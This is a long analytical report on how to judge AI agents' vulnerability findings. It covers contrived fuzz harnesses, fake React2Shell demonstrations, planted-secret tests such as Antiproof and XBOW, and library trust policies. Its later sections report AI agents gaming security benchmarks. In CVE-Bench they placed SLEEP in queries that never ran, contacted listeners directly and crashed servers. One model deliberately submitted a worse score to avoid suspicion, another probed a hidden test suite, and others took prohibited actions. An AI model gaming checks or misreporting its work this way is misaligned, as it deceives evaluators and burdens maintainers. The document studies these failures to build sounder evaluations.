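Ni and colleagues tested a tool that tracks data while the program runs, NodeMedic-FINE. On the 178 known command and code injections in the public benchmarks, it detected 61. It detected nothing in the new packages, where LLMVD.js had 29 valid PoVs for the same two types. Some of this has little to do with tracking, since NodeMedic-FINE can't read newer JavaScript and calls each package in a fixed way. (Jia helped develop NodeMedic-FINE, so the low score is unlikely to reflect a hostile test.)

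### Repairing the flaw

If a report depends on a flaw in the library, fixing the flaw should make the report disappear. Harness A would still produce its report no matter how `Publisher` changed. Harness C produces a genuine report when `Publisher` lacks the file-name check, and adding that check to `convert` would make the report disappear.

The result for harness B depends on where the repair goes. B never calls `convert`, so a check there wouldn't affect it, but a check in `runConverter` would stop B from triggering the detector and make the report look genuine.

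For known vulnerabilities, the developers' patch shows where the fix belongs, and the evaluator can run the harness on the code before and after that patch. PoC-Gym would suit this test because each task's formal description includes the patched project, although its three conditions use only the vulnerable one.

A new vulnerability has no patch yet, and the agent can't be trusted to write one when its reward depends on the result. *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tests agents on programs that run on blockchains, at first checked only that a repair stopped the original attack. Agents inserted a command at the start of the function to cancel every call, which blocked all legitimate users as well as the attack. The benchmark now also requires all past legitimate transactions to succeed.

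*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) sets more conditions for a patch. The patched project must build, survive ten runs of each PoV, and pass both its existing tests and the test the developers wrote for their own fix. The developers' test wouldn't exist for a new vulnerability.

Such tests might be quite informative for harness D. Suppose the project has a test in which `runHook` clears the cache. A patch that disables `runHook` would fail this test, but one that blocks only the word `jazze` would pass, so the evaluator would also have to try other markers. If no patch can stop arbitrary commands without breaking the tests, the library is probably meant to run such commands. This isn't conclusive, because the maintainers of HSQLDB chose to restrict a feature that had worked as designed.

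### Missing paths and false paths

A recorded run proves that a path exists under the conditions the harness set up. It doesn't show whether an outsider could reach the same function by another route, which is what QuartetFuzz's boundary principle concerns. Finding out usually means working out possible paths from the source code, and several ordinary features of Java make that difficult.

Reflection lets a program choose a class or method by name while it runs. If the name comes from a file or a request, the source code doesn't show which method the program will call, so the call graph may omit a call that the program can make.

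Dynamic dispatch also makes call paths hard to trace. A line such as `job.execute()` runs different code depending on what kind of object `job` is. Chen and colleagues give the example of Quartz, a Java scheduling library with 13 kinds of job. A tool designed to avoid missing calls connects the line to every possible method, and most of these connections may be false in any given program. VulnSage does this for Java when it can't work out the object's type. For JavaScript, it picks a function with the same name and number of arguments, which can miss the real function and add a wrong one.

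Whether a path exists can also depend on configuration. A settings file may control which class the program loads or whether a feature is on, so a path can exist on one company's server but not on another's.

PoCGen gives a rough measure of how many real paths a good tool misses. Simsek and colleagues used CodeQL's standard data-flow analysis for 72% of the known vulnerabilities in their main test, and it found no path in 39% of those cases. After they added more rules and dangerous functions, the analysis still found no path in 60% of the cases it had missed, or about 23% of all the cases analyzed. Some of these failures may have occurred because the analysis started at the wrong function. Even so, a rule that accepted a report only when CodeQL's standard analysis found a path might reject more than a third of real vulnerabilities.

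CodeQL's developers chose to keep false alarms low, while VulnSage's developers took a broader approach that produced many of them. In a random sample of 60 alerts, they judged 23 to be real vulnerabilities and the other 62% to be false. The false share in the full set is probably higher, because VulnSage produced exploits for 13 of the sampled alerts, nearly three times the rate in the full set. Of 40 alerts that the researchers examined after VulnSage had failed to produce an exploit, 21 were false, mostly because the program sanitized the input before it reached the dangerous function or because the analysis was imprecise.

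Language models may be better at finding paths than either tool. The first of LLMVD.js's agents missed only 6% of the files the public benchmarks list as vulnerable. About a quarter of its findings were in other files, though some may be real flaws the benchmarks don't list. But models depend on readable code. When the researchers renamed the variables and removed the comments in Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, LLMVD.js went from eight findings to none.

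Any test can also miss a real vulnerability because of the marker it checks for. PoCGen counts a command injection only if the package runs `/usr/bin/genpoc`. The package gitblame has a real command injection, and a known exploit with no slash in it works. But gitblame splits file paths at each slash, so `/usr/bin/genpoc` can never get through intact.

This suggests using paths from the source code as hints, not as a condition for acceptance. They can be very good hints, since PoCGen's success rate fell from 71% to 21% without them and the steps that depend on them. A recorded run is better evidence for acceptance because it can't contain a connection that doesn't exist.

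The checks on a recorded run tend to make different errors. The sink and call-stack checks rarely reject a real vulnerability, but they accept B and D. An entry-point list that includes every public function accepts D, while a short list rejects real flaws in functions that its author forgot. The list can also lead to rejecting a real flaw if the library passes the work to another thread, because the new thread's call stack won't show where the data came in. Data-flow tracking rejects a real flaw whenever it loses track of the string. The repair check accepts too much if the patch is crude, and it can't accept anything until someone has written a patch.

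If the agent earns a reward for each accepted report, wrongly accepting a report is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the agent can keep trying. VulnSage allows 20 attempts per alert and PoCGen up to 30. If a check wrongly accepted one contrived harness in 20, and each attempt were independent, an agent that submitted 20 of them would have at least one accepted 64% of the time. A person can review a wrongly rejected report, starting from the recorded path.

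## The case for accepting only attacks on an unmodified application

A recorded path shows what happened inside a program the agent built. Under the strictest view, nothing that happens in such a program earns credit. The agent may write harnesses freely while it searches, but to earn a reward it has to attack the software from outside, as shipped, in a standard configuration that someone else chose.

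For `Publisher`, the evaluator would run the website and give the agent its address. The agent could upload files and fill in forms, but it couldn't directly call `runConverter` or start a process on the server, so harnesses A and B would be worthless as evidence. Harness D would lead to a reward only if the website passed visitors' text to `runHook`.

### React2Shell's invalid demonstrations

In December 2025, many people published attacks that worked only on applications they had built themselves. React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, has a feature called Server Components that runs part of a page's code on the server. Lachlan Davidson found that an outsider could use it to run any code there. The React team and Vercel, the company behind the React-based framework Next.js, disclosed the flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, and released a patch on 3 December. The flaw received the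 maximum severity score of 10.

The patch was hard to interpret. Miggo, a security company, puts it at about 700 lines, many unrelated to the flaw, and believes the maintainers wanted to hide what they were fixing. Within a few hours, people were publishing demonstrations that seemed to work, but a working public attack took about 30 hours to appear.

A Next.js server has a list of functions that browsers may ask it to run, such as one that handles a button click. Next.js generates the list when a developer builds the application, and the server refuses requests for anything else. The invalid demonstrations came with their own example server, whose author had added a dangerous function to the list. One version added `runInThisContext`, which runs whatever JavaScript it receives. The server passed the altered list and the attacker's request to React's real code, then called the function that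 React returned, which ran the attacker's code.

When Miggo's researchers sent the same request to ordinary Next.js applications, nothing happened.

In a note on 4 December in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) wrote that a demonstration is invalid if it needs the developer to have explicitly exposed dangerous functions to the client. One of his examples was `child_process#exec`, which starts a process. Exposing that function would be dangerous with or without React2Shell.

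The example server worked like a contrived harness. An injection detector would have fired when `child_process#exec` started a process, and a trace would have shown the attacker's text passing through React's own code. Only the list was unrealistic, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know how Next.js generates it. Running the attack on an ordinary application exposed the problem without requiring that knowledge.

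The real attack needed one specially crafted web request to a server that handles Server Components. The server mishandled the request while unpacking it, before checking which function it called. The attacker therefore didn't need to log in, and the application didn't need to expose a dangerous function, or any function.

Davidson also worried that defenders who tried an invalid demonstration on their own site would see nothing happen and might conclude that the site was safe.

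### How many there were, and who wrote them

By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, a company that reviews published exploits by hand, had approved 128 React2Shell exploits from GitHub and blocked 127 (Baines, 2025, *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*). Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counts about 145 public demonstrations and says that most didn't trigger the real flaw. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the two companies probably used different standards. Neither says how many of the failures depended on an exposed function. Miggo mentions about a dozen copies of the example server it examined.

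Baines says the first wave was almost entirely AI-generated. Miggo also blames language models, and compares the example server to the work of coding agents that disable tests to make a program pass. Both seem to be judging from the published code, which is weaker evidence than a record of a model writing it. Miggo admits that its own researchers, and others at Datadog, spent time on a similar false lead, so people could have made the mistake without AI.

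Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's acceptance rate for GitHub exploits fell from about 51% in the previous couple of years to about 45% in 2026, and that fake AI-generated exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. However, the most common reason for rejection is that a submission contains no exploit code.

### A secret that only the target has

An evaluator can test one famous flaw by hand, but an agent can produce thousands of claims. The usual way to automate the test comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players prove they broke into a system by reading a secret stored there. The evaluator deploys an unmodified copy of the software, plants a random secret where outsiders shouldn't be able to get it, and gives the agent only a network connection. If the agent returns the secret, it has almost certainly got past some protection.

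Jazzer's marker string offers no such assurance, because the agent knows the word `jazze` and can pass it to a sink itself. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) suggests in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* using a random identifier called a UUID as the secret. A typical UUID has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so the agent has almost no chance of guessing the secret.

Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, describe a separate test for each thing an attacker might be able to do:

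- To show that it can read files, the agent has to return a secret from a file on the server.
- To show that it can run code, the agent has to make the server run a script that writes a secret into a new file. The agent doesn't know the secret, so being able to write files isn't enough.
- To show server-side request forgery, the agent receives a secret and has to make the server send it to a listener. The listener ignores the secret if it comes directly from the agent.

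The tests don't depend on which sink the attack used. A command injection and an unsafe deserialization can both pass the code-running test, so the evaluator doesn't need a list of dangerous functions.

Dolan-Gavitt gives a statistical reason for being this strict. Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If 10,000 people take the test, it will probably detect the one who is ill, but it will also give a positive result for about 100 who are healthy. Only about 1% of the positive results are correct. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false reports.

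### What these tests have found

Shakevsky and colleagues ran their system on 50 widely used projects. It first searched the source code for candidate vulnerabilities. Agents then tried to demonstrate each one both on a copy of the software with added checks that crash it when something goes wrong and from outside on a deployed system.

| Project | Candidates | Shown on the copy with added checks | Shown by an attack on the deployed system |
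|---|---|---|---|
| Tomcat | 98 | 34 | 32 |
| Jenkins | 81 | 2 | 1 |
| FreeBSD | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| QEMU | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

There were only 42% as many successful attacks on the unmodified application as on the instrumented copies. The other 58% aren't necessarily false, because some bugs, such as reading one byte too many, are hard to exploit by themselves, and the agents may have failed to exploit others. The paper says that a rejected attack doesn't show that the software is safe. The researchers chose 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities) when they published.

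Dolan-Gavitt's company, XBOW, sells an AI hacking tool. It tested the tool on applications that others had packaged as Docker images, which anyone can download and run, and planted secrets in files, databases and internal web servers. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, including a server-side request forgery in Apache Druid, a Java database. Only about 11 of the 174 allowed an attacker to run code, and one was an SQL injection. Nearly half were reflected cross-site scripting, in which a site sends an attacker's script back to a visitor's browser. Because the script runs on the visitor's computer, XBOW checks for it by opening the page in an automated browser. Antiproof doesn't cover reflected cross-site scripting yet.

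NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that XBOW's tool topped the US ranking on HackerOne, a site that manages bug bounties. Dolan-Gavitt credits this success to validating results with ordinary code instead of language models. But XBOW couldn't plant secrets on other companies' live websites, so the ranking is weak evidence about planted secrets.

Other developers are moving towards tests on running software. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a benchmark of known flaws in which each vulnerable version has a fixed environment and an external program that checks the result. *Codex Security now in research preview* says OpenAI's security agent can check findings against a running system if the user supplies a suitable environment. OpenAI says this can reduce false positives further, but gives no separate figure for the reduction.

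Requiring an outside attack seems more realistic now than it did in March 2025. That month, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) found that agents could exploit at most 13% of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, even with a description of each one. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version of this benchmark by February 2026, though some of that score may come from loopholes in that version.

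### Loopholes in the evaluator's set-up

One of those loopholes came from using a marker instead of a secret. For some SQL injections, the benchmark only checked whether the database log contained the command `SLEEP`, which makes a database pause. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that agents could pass by putting `SLEEP` in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires them to extract data from the database, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. This requirement may have excluded some valid findings, because an outsider who can add a command to a query may have found an injection even if the command doesn't run.

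Another loophole let agents pass the server-side request forgery check by contacting the evaluator's listener directly instead of through the web application. The new version accepts only requests from the application, as Antiproof does.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman looked for similar behaviour in an internal version of CVE-Bench at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The published benchmark counts making a website unresponsive as a success, so an agent could do this without breaking the scoring rules.

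XBOW had to change default passwords because its agents kept logging in as administrators, and it had to close network ports that the applications didn't need.

So agents can game this kind of test too. But the evaluator controls the environment these loopholes are in, and closing one closes it for every later attack. With harnesses, a reviewer has to look for new tricks in every submission.

Intended behaviour is harder to deal with. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the device. An agent could return the secret from one of these without finding a vulnerability.

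### Libraries and the cost of deployment

React is a library, but Next.js provides a standard way to deploy it. Many libraries have no standard deployment. An attack on JXPath, for example, would succeed through an older version of GeoServer and fail through an application that writes all its own queries. An evaluator could test a library through several well-known applications and accept an attack that works on any of them, but this would miss flaws that appear only in other applications.

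XBOW largely avoided the problem by using a language model to pick images that looked like mature web applications. This makes sense for a company looking for vulnerabilities in bulk, but it leaves library developers without a test.

Deployment also takes work. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of a person's time to set up and reproduce each vulnerability in CVE-Bench, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40. Agents can do some of this work. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that they handled simple library flaws well but consistently failed when they had to set up several components and log in. Newer agents do better. Antiproof's agents prepare their own environments, and its scan cost $31.79 for Tomcat and $10.73 for Jenkins, not counting the time people spent reviewing the environments.

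### Flaws outside the standard configuration

A standard configuration can hide a real vulnerability. According to Trend Micro, React2Shell doesn't work on applications that run only on Edge Runtime, a restricted environment that can't start processes. An evaluator who happened to choose that environment would have rejected Davidson's discovery.

Demonstration code raises a similar problem. XBOW's agent found that outsiders could read files through the demo application in a packaged copy of MapProxy, a map server. A strict evaluator might exclude this finding because nobody is supposed to run a demo in production, even though XBOW found the same demo exposed on real servers on the internet.

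An attack on a clean deployment shows that the software is vulnerable as shipped, but a particular site may have other defences. Davidson warned that some hosting companies had protections that stopped React2Shell on unpatched sites, so many bug bounty reports based on scans for unpatched software might be false.

### Who builds the test application

If the agent builds the application it attacks, it has the same freedom it had with the harness. It can expose a dangerous function, as in the invalid React2Shell demonstrations, or turn off a check.

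This can happen by accident. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had agents deploy about 25 web applications and look for vulnerabilities. The agents reported more than 200, each with an attack they had run against their own deployment. Another set of agents cut the list in half. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives, partly because some attacks worked only in the test environment. In one case, an automated job could reveal passwords for cloud services, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could start it.

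Changes to the application can also look deliberate. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system in which a separate agent checks whether the set-up takes shortcuts, either by replacing the project with a mock version or by inserting vulnerabilities into its code to make the attack easier. The checking agent is also a language model, so it could miss some of these shortcuts.

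In Antiproof, an agent prepares each environment, ordinary code confirms the version and settings, a language model judges whether the environment is realistic, and people review it. However, the settings have to match the claimed vulnerability, so the claim still influences the configuration. A stricter evaluator would choose the configuration before seeing any claims and would then reject every flaw in a feature that the configuration leaves off.

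## Where the views part: a library's responsibility and the agent's incentives

The choice between the four views depends on two questions. The first is whether a library always has a vulnerability when one of its public functions passes its argument to a sink. If it does, a traced path from a public function is enough evidence, and harness D is a real finding. If it depends on the application, someone has to say which arguments an outsider can control, either by writing the harness in advance or by choosing an application to attack.

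The other disagreement is about whether the agent writes contrived harnesses by accident or as a strategy. If they are accidents, inspection can remove most of them, and a filter that works now will keep working. But an agent that contrives them as a strategy will look for a way around each new filter, which favours the views that leave less under its control.

### Log4Shell beside harness D

Harness D passes the fuzzer's string to `runHook`, whose documented purpose is to run a command. The harness that reproduces Log4Shell passes the string to Log4j's error-logging method. Both harnesses call a public function of an unmodified library, and both trigger a detector. But Log4Shell is clearly a vulnerability, with the maximum severity score of 10.

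The difference is what a caller would expect. A programmer who calls `runHook` expects a program to start, while one who logs a visitor's mistyped user name expects a line of text in a file. Log4j, however, searched each message for special expressions and replaced them before writing it. One kind made it contact a remote server, which could send back code to run. In Meumertzheim's log, the input that triggered the detector contains `${jndi:ldap://g.co/`, and the stack trace runs from the logging method through the code that replaces expressions to the remote lookup.

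A trace doesn't record expectations. The path through Log4j is longer, but its length isn't why it is a vulnerability. The developers of `Publisher` could add ten methods between `runHook` and `ProcessBuilder` without changing who supplies the command.

Jazzer's developers were careful about what their result showed. Besides admitting to hindsight, Meumertzheim warns that Jazzer "only finds the vulnerability when fuzzing log4j itself". So he doesn't claim that fuzzing an application that used Log4j would have found the flaw. Someone first had to decide to test a logging library with hostile messages. That decision was sound, because applications constantly log what strangers type, but Jazzer did not check it, as it does not check the choice of input in harness D.

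Google (2021) awarded Code Intelligence $25,000 for the new detector, as part of a partnership to fuzz Log4j continuously. The AIxCC organisers later reused Log4Shell as a challenge, and AIxCC's *Brick Pony* lists the harness they supplied as `SimpleLoggerFuzzer`. They also added an `ENABLE_JNDI` setting, which according to AIxCC should not be on by default. They could do this with some confidence because it was already well known how the flaw worked and who could exploit it.

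### Similar functions, different verdicts

Many libraries fall between `runHook` and Log4j's logging method. Their functions interpret text in a small language that is powerful enough to run code. Three such cases in the autumn of 2022 each ended differently.

| Library | What the caller's text could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HSQLDB | An SQL statement could call any static Java method | The maintainers accepted the report and restricted the default |
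| Commons Text | Placeholders in a text could contact a server or run code | The maintainers published a vulnerability and restricted the default, but called the behaviour intended |
| JXPath | A query could load any Java class | Google withdrew the vulnerability record |

The HSQLDB and JXPath records have consecutive CVE numbers. NVD's *CVE-2022-41853 Detail*, on HSQLDB, opens with a warning that people who use the library on untrusted input may be vulnerable to remote code execution, and the original NVD entry on JXPath opened in almost the same words. Code Intelligence rated the severity of the HSQLDB flaw 9.8 out of 10.

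Procedure may explain some of the difference in outcome. NVD's *CVE-2022-40160 Detail*, a second JXPath record from OSS-Fuzz, includes a complaint that nobody contacted the maintainers before requesting the CVE number, and that Google broke the numbering rules by allocating it. An earlier conversation with the maintainers might have led to a changed default, as it did for HSQLDB.

Commons Text is the closest of the three to harness D. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *CVE-2022-42889* (2022), the affected method is clearly documented to replace placeholders, some of which are meant to run code. The foundation contrasts this with Log4Shell, where the dangerous text could arrive in an ordinary log message. It knew of no application that passed untrusted text to the method. The maintainers still changed the default to limit the damage if an application failed to check its input.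 A vulnerability record can therefore exist for behaviour that the maintainers intended, so such records are a poor standard for deciding whether harness D shows a real vulnerability.

An older flaw in log4net, Log4j's counterpart for Microsoft's .NET platform, is a clearer example. A hostile configuration file could abuse an XML feature that pulls in outside content. The flaw scored 9.8, and the maintainers fixed it. But Apache Logging Services' *Security* now says that it no longer counts as a vulnerability, because an attacker would need to control the configuration file, which the current policy treats as trusted. The flaw's status changed only because the maintainers changed their written assumption about the attacker, since the path through the old code is the same.

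### How maintainers draw the line

The Log4j maintainers sort data by who controls it. They trust configuration, which comes from whoever runs the application, and they trust the parts of a logging call that a programmer normally writes into the source code. They don't trust the content that an application logs for its users. This gives different answers for harnesses that look almost identical:

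```java
log.error(text);              // a message: untrusted
log.error(text, user);        // a format string: trusted
LogManager.getLogger(text);   // a logger's name: trusted
```

In the second line, `text` is a template into which Log4j inserts `user`. On a version with the Log4Shell flaw, the first two lines would probably both trigger Jazzer's detector. Under the current policy, only the first line represents an attack on Log4j, because Apache Logging Services considers a program that takes its format strings from untrusted sources to be misusing the library.

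Apache Commons has a much shorter rule. Its maintainers say that calls to their libraries will usually do what the caller asks, as calls to Java's standard library do, and they ask people not to report behaviour that would be legitimate there. The standard library's `ProcessBuilder` starts whatever program its caller names, so `runHook` would be legitimate under this rule.

Some Commons developers might put it differently. In a mailing-list discussion of what the libraries should guarantee, Harold (2023) wrote that passing untrusted input to `Runtime.exec()`, another way of starting a process, is "definitely something we should fix". He added that he didn't know whether any Commons library did this, so he may not have been thinking of a method that exists to run commands.

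The developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data, publish a long list of things they don't consider vulnerabilities. The list includes problems that appear only when an application uses the library in a way the documentation doesn't support, and command lines that an attacker tricks someone into running, since the attacker could have had them run something worse. It also includes a class of injection that uses line-break characters, which can end one command in a network protocol and start another. Many security tools would report an outsider's ability to insert these characters, but the curl developers consider it a feature that users can send them.

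These policies mostly agree about harness B, which calls an internal method directly. The blog post *Not a security issue* (2026) cites the policy of Django, a Python web framework, which gives examples of invalid reports where the reporter passes unchecked input to an internal function and then blames the function. Another post, *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, describes an actual report of this kind, whose attached program called an internal decoding function and skipped the safeguards around it. The report never showed how an outsider could do the same. The developer who received it also received a report closer to harness D, about a method for adding headers to web responses. The supposed attack required an application to put a stranger's text straight into those headers.

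### What a path check can't supply

`Publisher`'s documentation describes `runHook` only as "Runs the given command" and doesn't specify who may choose the command. No trace can supply that information. A better tracer would show more precisely how the string got from `runHook` to `ProcessBuilder`, but nobody disputes that it got there.

Looking at the application doesn't fully settle whether the library is at fault either. According to Field Effect (2026), a researcher published code in August 2026 that attacks applications which receive Log4j's log records from other systems and rebuild them as Java objects. The Log4j maintainers closed the report because the danger came from accepting untrusted objects. An evaluator who required an attack on a real application might have accepted this one, even though the maintainers would still have said that Log4j had no vulnerability.

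An attack can show whether an application is vulnerable, but whether the library's developers have to fix anything depends on what they promised. Apache Logging Services' *Frequently Reported Vulnerabilities* explains why a library often can't detect on its own whether an application is vulnerable. Some applications fill a particular store of logging data only with their own request numbers, while others put visitors' web headers in it, and Log4j can't distinguish between the two.

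An evaluator therefore needs a stated trust boundary, which can be very short. According to *Not a security issue*, Piotr Karwasz, who works on Log4j, finds that most borderline reports describe real behaviour that the project's policy excludes, and that a line of documentation on whether an argument is trusted usually resolves them. For `runHook`, that line might be "The command must not come from website visitors". A reviewer could then reject Harness D as contrived without guessing.

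Such statements are patchy. The same post's author collected about five hundred repositories with some kind of threat model, but the files had many different names. A standard format for listing what a project does and doesn't consider a security issue has existed for a couple of years, but the author hadn't seen a scanner that used it. The Apache Software Foundation accepts security models of any length, from the brief Commons rule to the detailed model for Airflow, a system for scheduling data jobs.

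Even a detailed policy leaves gaps. Log4j's maintainers haven't decided whether to trust the keys in that store of logging data. Their policy treats logger names as trusted, but their list of known vulnerabilities includes one in Log4cxx, the C++ version, that requires a hostile logger name. They accept responsibility for it because Log4cxx produced malformed HTML, which breaks another of their rules. A program that applied only the rule about logger names would have rejected the report.

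For a single function, a statement from the maintainers that predates the report would settle whether the library is at fault. To settle the broader disagreement, researchers could collect public functions that lead to sinks and ask each library's maintainers, before anyone files a report, which arguments an attacker may control. They could then test how well a traced path predicts the answers. VulnSage's results suggest it would predict them poorly, but those results rest on the researchers' judgement rather than the maintainers'.

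### The case that they are accidents

The best evidence that agents produce these harnesses by accident is that they often behave better when they know the rules. *Not a security issue* reports that AI scanners run on curl's source code found the project's policy and applied it to their own results. One scanner found that curl processed a list without limiting its depth, and it built a 150,000-line configuration file that triggered a crash report from AddressSanitizer. It filed the problem as an ordinary bug because an attacker would need to control the user's configuration or command line, and the policy doesn't count such cases as security issues.

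A scanner designed to produce findings regardless of their validity would have kept that one. The author also saw fewer useless results than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy, but gives no counts. The post doesn't mention a reward for each finding, which might lead an agent to contrive harnesses on purpose rather than by accident. Similarly, most of the fake functions in HarnessAgent disappeared when three of its four models got better information.

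*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* argues that AI systems invent unrealistic conditions in order to have something to report, most often when someone asks them to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious flaws. This is consistent with both views, since the model might be misreading the library or might have learned that people prefer a finding to an empty report. PoC-Gym's manual review can't distinguish between these explanations either, because a program that imitates the vulnerable library could be a trick or the result of confusion.

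Maintainers have to read the reports in either case. Log4j maintainer ppkarwasz (2026) estimates in *Addressing AI-slop in security* that perhaps one report in twenty describes even a minor legitimate issue.

### The case that they are a strategy

In tests on other tasks, some agents cheat often. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time.

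If the same rates applied to the 472 harnesses that the FuzzingBrain team generated for Chromium, about four would be contrived at 0.8%, and almost 300 at 62.8%. There is no particular reason to expect the rates to carry over, but even the lower one would leave a few contrived harnesses for a reviewer to find. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan making a similar point, that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and that small rates add up.

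A cheating rate doesn't show whether an agent adapts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. They trained copies of each on invented documents about the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work. One copy of each learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave every copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

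The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Training had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought would earn a reward.

The 87% was close to the late version's normal rate, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. With a harness filter, an agent like this might stop writing contrived harnesses if it believed that the evaluator would reject them, but it would have no reason to avoid the ones it expected the evaluator to accept. Højmark and colleagues describe how a model of this kind might work hard to pass certain tests and then redirect its effort if it came to believe that the tests no longer determined its reward.

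They also collect some cases from other developers' and evaluators' reports. One Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a test suite it wasn't supposed to see. In both cases, the model acted deliberately and took account of how someone would check its work.

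Neither Gray Swan nor Højmark and colleagues measured fuzz harnesses. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. According to AISI, no one had prompted the models to cheat, and its figures are minimums because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases. However, AISI counts any action outside the permitted scope as cheating, so a model counted as cheating may have attacked a forbidden computer without faking a vulnerability.

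### Training, retries and filters

Training can turn a mistake into a strategy without the agent changing its intentions or knowing that it's cheating. Suppose an agent writes harness B by mistake during training and receives a reward for Jazzer's report. Training makes whatever led to the reward more likely, so the agent will write more harnesses like B. If the developers add a filter that rejects B but accepts a harness that changes a library's settings, the agent will learn to write more of the second kind.

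An agent that has finished training can still adapt within a single task by retrying. Telling it why each harness failed makes this easier, but it is also the best way to help an agent that has made an honest mistake. The rules for feedback, and for penalties like the one AIxCC waived for harness faults, should therefore depend on whether contrived harnesses come from honest mistakes or from the agent's incentives.

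An experiment could test whether the contrived harnesses are accidents or the agent is adapting to the filters. Researchers would pick libraries whose developers have already fixed a known injection flaw, so nearly every report would be false. They would reward an agent for each report and add filters one at a time. The first might reject harnesses that start a process themselves, the second those that call internal methods, and the third those that change security settings. After adding each filter, they would let the agent continue training or retrying and count the contrived harnesses that got through. Accidents would be the better explanation if the number fell and stayed down, but if it recovered as new kinds of contrived harness appeared, the agent would be adapting.

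The researchers could borrow the method of Højmark and colleagues to find out whether the agent was responding to the reward or struggling with the task. One copy of the agent would learn that any Jazzer report earns credit, and another would learn that a report earns credit only if the library's developers confirm it. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both copies. The experiment would need to be large, because an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would produce only two or three contrived harnesses in 300 attempts. The researchers would also need each library's developers to state its trust boundary beforehand, because otherwise the researchers couldn't agree on whether to count harness D.
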